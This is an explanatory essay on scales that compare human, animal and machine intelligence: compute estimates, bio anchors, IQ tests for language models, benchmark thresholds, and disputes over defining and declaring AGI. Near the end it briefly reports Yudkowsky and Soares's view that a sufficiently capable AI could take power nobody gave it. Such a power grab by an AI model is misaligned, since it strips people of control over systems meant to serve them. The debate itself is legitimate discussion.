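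## Graphs and tests that put people, animals and machines on one scale

Researchers have often put people, animals and machines on one chart or given them the same test, even though a single order may not cover all minds. To place humans on the scale, some researchers calculated a position from brain anatomy, some used their judgement, and some tested people. The oldest of these charts use computing power as the axis, which has a defined unit.

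### Brains in instructions per second

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to work out how fast a computer must be to do a brain's work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work comes to

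$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts it at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's chart plots computing speed against memory, both on logarithmic axes. Each animal or machine appears at the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate its behaviour. A self-driving vehicle with 100 MIPS appears near a housefly, which has 100,000 neurons.

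The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of the calculation. By Moravec's figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would make the brain only 1,000 times the retina and put it at 1 million MIPS. He found support for his higher estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about 1/30 of his estimate for a whole brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the match shows only that the estimate isn't absurd.

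The chart also compares people and computers in only one direction, by the computing power needed to imitate a person. The caption in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* explains that a 100-million-MIPS computer might be programmed to think like a person, but a person can't imitate such a computer, because people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. If the chart rated people by the computers they could imitate, they would drop at least fourteen orders of magnitude, far below a pocket calculator.

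Moravec estimated when a $1,000 machine would reach the brain's level. Personal computers had about 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionth of that level, so they needed twenty more doublings. At one doubling a year, they would reach it in 2017, and at one every 18 months, in 2027. He predicted that it would happen in the 2020s.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century on a similar axis, the instructions per second that $1,000 buys. The line bends upward even on a logarithmic axis, because this figure doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, adds human levels to the graph. It counts a brain as $10^{16}$ calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy around 2023, and humanity as ten billion brains.

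Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed is a hundred times Moravec's. On a line that doubles every year, that difference moves the date by less than seven years, so even very large errors in the estimate for the brain change the date relatively little. The date is more sensitive to the choice of axis. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead measures how fast a system passes signals between its parts. It estimates the brain's speed at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS (traversed edges per second), within a factor of ten of the supercomputers of the time. A machine could match the brain on one of these axes years before the other.

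The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card, the RTX 4090, that does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure of 100 trillion for a brain. The card alone was not enough to make a humanlike robot. Edge's *The Singularity* makes the same sort of forecast, but concedes that while the hardware part is widely accepted, the software part is "more controversial".

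The hardware lacks training, among other things. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. A single computer as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain would need about 32 years to do that many, and GPT-3 was still far from matching a person.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy moved the human benchmark to the scale of training computation. She wanted to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation a brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, then adjusted for better algorithms. The date depends on when cheaper chips and bigger budgets make that training affordable.

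Estimates of the brain's computation were uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* sorts them into four groups by method. Moravec's estimate from the retina belongs to the group that compares part of a brain with a program that does the same job. Estimates in another group are based on counting the signals that pass between neurons.

Cotra used several "anchors", each a different estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI. One group assumed a network about as large as a brain, trained on tasks that last seconds, weeks or years. Another anchor added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over the whole of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. By weighting these anchors, she got a probability for each year, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

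In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks the method through an invented dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power is easy to graph. A brain shows how much computing power a mind needed when evolution built it, but people use different methods, and the requirement keeps falling as researchers learn more.

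A brain runs on about 20 watts, but Yudkowsky argues that nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison looks silly because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks comparing their computation would look just as silly to someone who understood how brains and AGI systems use it.

Cotra's model did account for progress in algorithms, by assuming that the computing power required halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that new methods do more than reduce the computing power that old ones need. He calculated that, at that rate, someone with the techniques of 2006 could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He considered this plainly false.

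He also pointed to the record. The dialogue has Moravec's 1988 book predicting strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain. They did so in 2008, and strong AI didn't follow. (Some readers object that Moravec was dating only the hardware, and that he gave 2030 for a personal computer of the same power.)

The energy comparison proves less than Yudkowsky wants it to. AI systems have improved reliably with more training computation, but nobody has found that they improve reliably as they draw more watts for the same computation. That is a reason to use training computation as an axis, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with the brain. Yudkowsky is right, though, that it doesn't establish where human ability lies on that axis.

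Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with what happened. It relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson had extended to account for AI speeding up its own development. Crox checked the assumed growth rates against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

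They were close on spending and chip prices. Roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. But even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier systems still had a lot of room to improve.

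The essay puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. By a rough calculation, closing it would take 21.6 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of 9.9 years. If the brain estimate, one of the disputed anchors, were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the slower forecast would move by 5.4 years.

Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the effective compute required from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, because he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The two changes together moved the date to about 2030.

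Astral Codex Ten observes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, but this isn't independent support, because the same fast progress shaped that mood. Crox could check how fast the line rises against data, but not how high to place the human mark, and his lower figure depends on a rough estimate. Until AGI arrives, an anchor can only be proved too low, which happens when somebody trains a system with that much computation and doesn't get AGI. The essay considers the shortest anchor already ruled out, because AI systems manage most tasks that take people seconds and AGI hasn't arrived.

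Even with its stated uncertainty, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single fixed values. Yudkowsky thought a new paradigm would arrive before 2050. The essay says none has appeared, but others would count the reasoning models of 2024. Both sides can agree that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's.

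### School ages on the same axis

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 graph also has effective compute on the vertical axis. He estimates that physical computation and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year. By his count, GPT-4 was 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude above GPT-2, and he expects about five more between 2023 and 2027. He labels the side of the graph with human equivalents, from "preschooler" for GPT-2 through "elementary schooler" and "smart high schooler" to an automated AI researcher.

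Cotra at least calculated her human marks. Aschenbrenner put his beside the line because GPT-2's writing reminded him of a small child's and GPT-4 did well on school exams. A preschooler can't be placed on a scale of training computation. Someone who thought GPT-4 was more like a well-read adult with severe memory loss could change the label without moving any point on the graph.

The scale of school ages also ends where the forecast begins. A preschooler and a high-school senior are about thirteen years apart. After another thirteen years, the senior is about thirty and may have a profession, but has gained far less ability than over the previous thirteen. Aschenbrenner therefore switches from ages to an occupation. The next jump in computation is as large as the last, and the graph is supposed to show whether the jump in ability is as large too.

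The labels reflect the enormous improvement that people who used both models saw over those five or so orders of magnitude. It would be rash to assume that the next five will change little, so the forecast should be taken seriously, but this improvement doesn't show where a researcher belongs on the axis.

### IQ tests for language models

A machine can take the same IQ test as a person, which seems to remove the judgement from comparing them. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test and reported in Scientific American that its verbal IQ was 155, higher than 99.9% of the people in the test's norming sample. Yet ChatGPT failed a riddle that asks for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

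An IQ score is a rank among people. It shows how many of them would do worse on the same questions, and ChatGPT's 155 is a valid comparison in that sense. The comparison becomes misleading when someone treats the score as a measure of the ability behind the answers.

For that reading to work, the test must relate to ability in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance:

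$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{person}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{machine}).$$

A person and a machine of equal ability should have the same chance of any given score. Vocabulary questions can fail this condition. People learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so those who reason well tend to learn more words, and a large vocabulary is evidence of good reasoning in people. A language model has been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, including dictionaries, so it may reason less well than a person with the same vocabulary.

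*A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a short program that scored around the human average on several published IQ tests without learning anything. It used rules for common types of question, such as number sequences, and couldn't follow a conversation or plan a shopping trip.

Published questions may also have been in a model's training data. On the website Tracking AI, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025 on a public test from Mensa Norway and 116 on a set of questions that the site keeps offline. About one person in 120 scores 136 or more, and about one in seven scores 116 or more. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so leaked questions may not explain the whole gap. But a forecaster who plotted "machine IQ" against time would get quite different lines from the two sets.

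### A test for any agent at all

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that doesn't start from people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as its average success over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

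Suppose one agent earns full reward in an environment that takes 3 bits to describe and no reward in any other. Its score is $2^{-3}$, or 0.125. Another agent earns full reward in three environments of 5 bits each and scores $3 \times 2^{-5}$, or about 0.094. The first agent ranks higher, although it succeeds in only one environment.

The formula includes every task and derives the weights from the tasks' complexity, which addresses the objection that any list of tasks and weights is arbitrary. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a language with a built-in command for one of the 5-bit environments would make that environment the simplest of all. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can change scores drastically, and they therefore call the measure entirely subjective. $K$ is also uncomputable,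 so practical tests can only approximate the score.

In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave such a test, made up of seven exercises, to twenty people and a learning program. In each exercise the player moves around a network of cells, from three in the easiest to nine in the hardest. Two other objects also move around, one leaving rewards and the other leaving penalties. The player has to discover the rules from the results. Rewards and penalties balance, so a player who moves at random can expect a score of zero.

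The program used Q-learning, a textbook method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation and adjusts the estimates after each reward. The program can't read, speak or recognise a face, but its average score was close to the human average.

The researchers concluded that the experiment raised questions about the test, since the result, taken at face value, puts an elementary program level with people on a scale of general intelligence. Three objects on nine cells have at most $9^3 = 729$ arrangements, few enough to store in a table. Because the symbols were meaningless, people could not use advantages such as language, knowledge of the physical world and experience with other people. What a player learned in one exercise also helped little in the next.

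With only twenty participants and seven tiny environments, the result can't show whether the definition is wrong. A fuller sample of environments might separate people from Q-learning. But the formula gives most of the weight to simple environments, so even a longer test may not separate them.

### Children and programs in an animal laboratory

Comparative psychologists have long tested minds that can't follow instructions. For instance, they hide food behind a barrier and watch whether the animal goes around it. The Animal-AI environment recreates such experiments in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, see-through barriers and food. For a 2019 competition, its designers prepared 900 tests in ten categories and kept them hidden while entrants trained their programs.

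Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues then had 52 children aged six to ten play a selection of the tests, and published the results in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). Children of every age did better overall than the 30 AI systems in the comparison and than the competition's two best entries.

The children and the programs did about equally well on basic navigation, such as finding food in the open and getting to it. The programs did much worse when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by ruling out the other places, or remember that food still existed after it went out of sight. Tool use was hard for both groups.

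No school-age label would fit this profile. The programs did as well as six- to ten-year-olds at steering towards food they could see, but much worse than six-year-olds once the food disappeared. A developer could raise a program's total score by training it to navigate faster, and it would still lose track of hidden food.

Giving both groups the same arena doesn't remove every difference. The children had years of experience with solid objects, and many had probably played video games, while the programs knew only the arena. The study therefore compares what each could do when tested, not how quickly each learns. It also provides little evidence about today's systems. Children still did better than language models in the same arena in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf and colleagues, 2024), but that study tested models from 2024.

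### Profiles with a human reference

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the reference. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists developed from the correlations between people's test scores, and gives each a maximum of ten points. An AI system that is far better than the reference adult at mathematics still gets only ten points for it, so its extra skill there can't make up for a weakness elsewhere.

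| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, but the table shows that three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all. Those three account for just 7 of GPT-5's points, so if they stay where they are, the total can't exceed 77, however well the other seven do. One of them, long-term memory storage, is the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, and both models score zero on it. It would therefore be careless to predict a total of 100 in early 2029 by extending a line through the totals.

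The equal weights are a choice, as any weights would be. The list of abilities also comes from how test scores correlate in people, so it shares some of the problems of IQ tests. The profile reduces these problems by, for example, testing memory directly, where an IQ test might infer it from something else. Whether any total on such a scale could mark the arrival of AGI is a separate question.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description of every level. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. METR's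 time horizon is similarly the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

Unlike an IQ, a level on these scales doesn't depend on who else took the test. The scales also show what a benchmark actually tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a test of logical reasoning drawn from civil-service exams also required a lot of specialist knowledge, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to logic.

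Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in science knowledge and 3 in quantitative reasoning. One question demands level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and another demands level 1 in knowledge and level 5 in reasoning. Given this profile, the model will probably answer the first question and fail the second, which demands more reasoning ability than it has. Averages would hide this difference, because each question has an average demand of 3 and the model has an average ability of 3.75.

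Zhou and colleagues tested this use of the scales on 15 language models. Predictions based on the demand levels were better than those from the standard methods they tried, especially on kinds of task the predictor hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that the scales capture something about the questions and the models. To be compared with the models, people would still have to answer the same questions and get profiles of their own. The written levels also don't guarantee that a step from 2 to 3 is as large as one from 3 to 4.

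### When the human mark could have landed somewhere else

A useful test of any of these scales is to ask what observation would have moved the human mark. If the children in the simulated arena had lost to the programs, the published comparison would have shown it. The twenty people in the 2011 experiment could have been far ahead of Q-learning, but they weren't, and the researchers learned something about their test from that. A better count of what the retina does would move Moravec's mark too. That would correct the estimate of the brain's computation, but it wouldn't show that a computer of that speed can think.

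Nothing in the data could have changed where Aschenbrenner placed the "high-schooler" label on his graph. The label makes the graph easier to remember, as Einstein's place on the staircase does, but it adds no evidence for the forecast.

Testing people isn't enough if the result is then reduced to one number. An IQ score is based on thousands of human test-takers, but it still misleads when it hides that a program knows the words but can't solve the riddle. Cotra's anchors combined several parts into one date, but she also reported the parts separately, so Crox could later find the one that was wrong. A forecaster who plots only GPT-5's score of 57 leaves out its zero for long-term memory, which is the entry in the table most likely to delay the date.

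## Whether any score marks the arrival of AGI

A forecaster with a sound scale and a dependable curve still has to know which point on the curve marks the arrival of AGI. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows this. A forecaster can extend a trend in a measure such as perplexity, but nobody can say in advance which perplexity brings which ability, so the trend gives no date for the ability. They also note that better algorithms can make such a graph irrelevant. Their book therefore doesn't try to predict when somebody will train an AI with $10^{27}$ operations, or what would follow.

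Their claim is too strong for abilities that models already have in part, but nearly right for abilities that no model has shown. Suppose three models have perplexities of 12, 10 and 8 and chess ratings of 600, 800 and 1,000. A forecaster can plot one against the other and guess that a perplexity of 6 will bring a rating of about 1,200. She can do this because the weaker models already play some chess. If none of them could play, she would have no ratings to plot. AGI would presumably require abilities of both kinds.

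### An unknown height and an undefined one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody knows where the threshold for AGI is. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability has the special importance that people attach to AGI.

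A cook with a thermometer can run into either problem. An unfamiliar oil will start to smoke at a fairly definite temperature, but she won't know which until she heats it. She can't determine by experiment the exact temperature at which a soup becomes "hot", because the word isn't defined that precisely. She has to pick a number, and another cook may pick a different one. In both cases she can predict when the thermometer will read 80°C.

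### Chess, where the mark was on the scale

Computer chess had neither problem. People and programs can play each other, so both can be rated on the same Elo scale. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places the first complete chess program, from 1957, at around 800, though it cautions that its sources for the early years are poor. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. From 1957 to 2006, the best programs gained about 43 points a year on average.

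Forecasters who extended this trend did well. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil predicted from the improvement of chess programs that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. AI Impacts also reproduces a chart from a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, which continues past a point labelled "now" at about 1993, and finds the continuation approximately correct. The article came out after Deep Blue's victory, so this is weaker evidence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but they had no such trend to extend.

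Even in chess, a forecaster had to say which event she meant. In 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against the champion, but as AI Impacts points out, this doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. If we ignore draws, a player rated 100 points below her opponent should win about 36% of their games, and she would win at least four games in about one of every eight six-game matches. Another nine years passed before a program had a higher rating than any person. Both events are definite, though, so people who disagree about computers can still agree on the dates.

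It was easier to agree that Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion than to agree on what the win meant. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had been a proxy for thinking but suddenly mattered much less after Deep Blue won. Extrapolating computers' chess ratings gave a good estimate of when one would beat the champion, but it would have been a very poor way to predict the date of AGI.

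### Go, and the width of "human-level"

The board game Go had an equally clear threshold. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Slate Star Codex notes that Go programs had improved fairly gradually until then and that AlphaGo was a big leap. Coulom knew exactly what event he was forecasting, but he guessed wrong because progress sped up.

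In both games, programs spent decades somewhere between a human beginner and the best human player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates the beginner's level to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. A collection of such histories from AI Impacts (2020) includes faster cases:

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
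| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The rows cover different ranges of human performance. The three years for ImageNet, for example, are the time machines took to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* reports that backgammon took about two decades, and finds that the clearest fast cases were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

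The point at which computers reached "human level" at chess could be dated anywhere from 1957 to 2006, depending on which people they are compared with. For AGI, the forecaster has to choose the tasks as well as the people. Suppose only two tasks matter. On the first, AI passes the average person in 2024 and the best expert in 2030. On the second, it passes them in 2028 and 2045. AI is then better than the average person at both tasks in 2028, and better than the best experts at both in 2045. Two forecasters who expect the same progress on both tasks can therefore disagree by 17 years about when AI reaches human level.

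### Economic, cognitive and test-based definitions

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups: those based on an AI system's impact on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests. They argue that each group has a fatal flaw.

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor like the focus on impact but object that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. For example, if society doesn't let AI systems independently run experiments on people, no AI system can do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. Laboratory tests therefore can't establish whether a system meets the charter's definition.

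Cognitive definitions of AGI concern the mind itself, such as whether a system truly understands causes and can reason and plan as we do. Inner workings are hard to observe, so researchers use behaviour as a substitute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is closer to being testable, but humans can acquire a very large number of skills.

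Test-based definitions are much easier to check. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. But developers can tailor a system to the exam, so it can pass without being very useful. The most famous test is Alan Turing's, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025 and that the result got very little news coverage.

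A single system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a successor to o3 that can find any page on the internet and run any program. Language models are mediocre at chess, but this system would be superhuman because it would download a chess engine. It might well pass Metaculus's exams too. But it couldn't acquire new skills from experience unless its developers retrained it, so it would fall short of ARC Prize's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect it to fail badly at many real-world tasks.

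OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Someone who had defined AGI by hard mathematics could have announced its arrival that month. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the model with the definition in OpenAI's charter. It reports scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflows with many steps. These two scores don't directly measure the charter's "most economically valuable work", but they make it hard to argue that Astra outperforms people at most of it.

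### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were owed, about $100 billion in total.

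A threshold of $100 billion in profits gives forecasters a number to predict, but profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as well as capability. OpenAI could reach the threshold with a modest system that half the world pays for, and might never reach it with a system as good as any human expert if a rival gave away something equally good.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified one or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't explain how the panel would decide.

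The panel never had to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI (2026) says that under a new agreement of April 2026, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Willison reads the new text the same way. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies replaced their earlier attempts to define AGI by a sentence, a sum of money and a panel with calendar dates.

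### The case that there is no milestone

A contract may fail because it uses the wrong definition of AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that no definition would work. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a real milestone because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and its effects to be slow. Little will change outside the laboratory on the day a system crosses some threshold, because companies will still have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments will have to write new rules. With electricity and computers, this took decades.

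They make a similar point about danger by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access and authority people give it. They conclude that no level of capability is enough by itself to make humanity lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this, since they think a sufficiently capable system could take power that nobody had given it.

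The argument from slow adoption is convincing about the economy, but it doesn't show that capability has no important levels. Electricity took decades to spread, yet we can date the first power stations. A forecaster who defines AGI by what a system can do may accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and expect the effects to come later.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that progress might jump if AI systems could keep improving themselves without being held back by slow experiments or limited computing power, and they want early warning systems for this. They don't think this possibility makes AGI a useful milestone, because a system could meet the usual definitions of AGI long before or long after it gained this ability.

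*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how sceptical the "normal technology" position is. In an interview, Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions. According to the post, it is hard to imagine such a system that wouldn't be AGI, or very nearly. If that is right, part of the disagreement is about what to call these systems, and forecasters could avoid that part by asking when executives will be able to rely on them for such decisions.

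### Two scores that reached the top

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 let us test candidate thresholds against what happened. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, where players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment, so human performance looks like a natural threshold. The best AI systems that spring were far below it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

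In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory. The standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The second preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard one.

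There are good arguments for both harnesses. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so preserving the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the environments in the standard harness, which is also the fairer way to compare models. AI had reached the human level on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026 with its reasoning preserved, but not in the standard harness. Mixing the two also distorts the trend. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

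ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. For each level, it used the median among those who finished, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but the separation lasted about six months.

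Efficiency can also be measured in money. Astra's run at the highest reasoning setting cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same amount would have paid for about 1,350 attempts, far more than the number of games in the benchmark. ARC Prize's definition requires an AGI to learn "as efficiently as a human can". By these figures, Astra was more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in money.

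ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated its reasons in September, saying that the environments follow fixed rules and have definite goals, while the real world is far more open-ended. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the ceiling with a score of 98%. The same month, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, about fourteen months after launch. If someone in 2025 had chosen a score of 90% on these problems as the mark of AGI, the threshold would have been hard and clearly defined, and Astra would have passed it.

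Yet progress on other tests was uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The next day, the firm released a new version of its index with harder tasks, so a forecaster who had picked a threshold on the old version would have needed a new threshold.

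### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a briefing for Astra's launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman's reply to Huang, which leaves open whether the era begins with Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

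If AGI had a threshold like the one in chess, it would matter which of three models had crossed it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it much the same thing.

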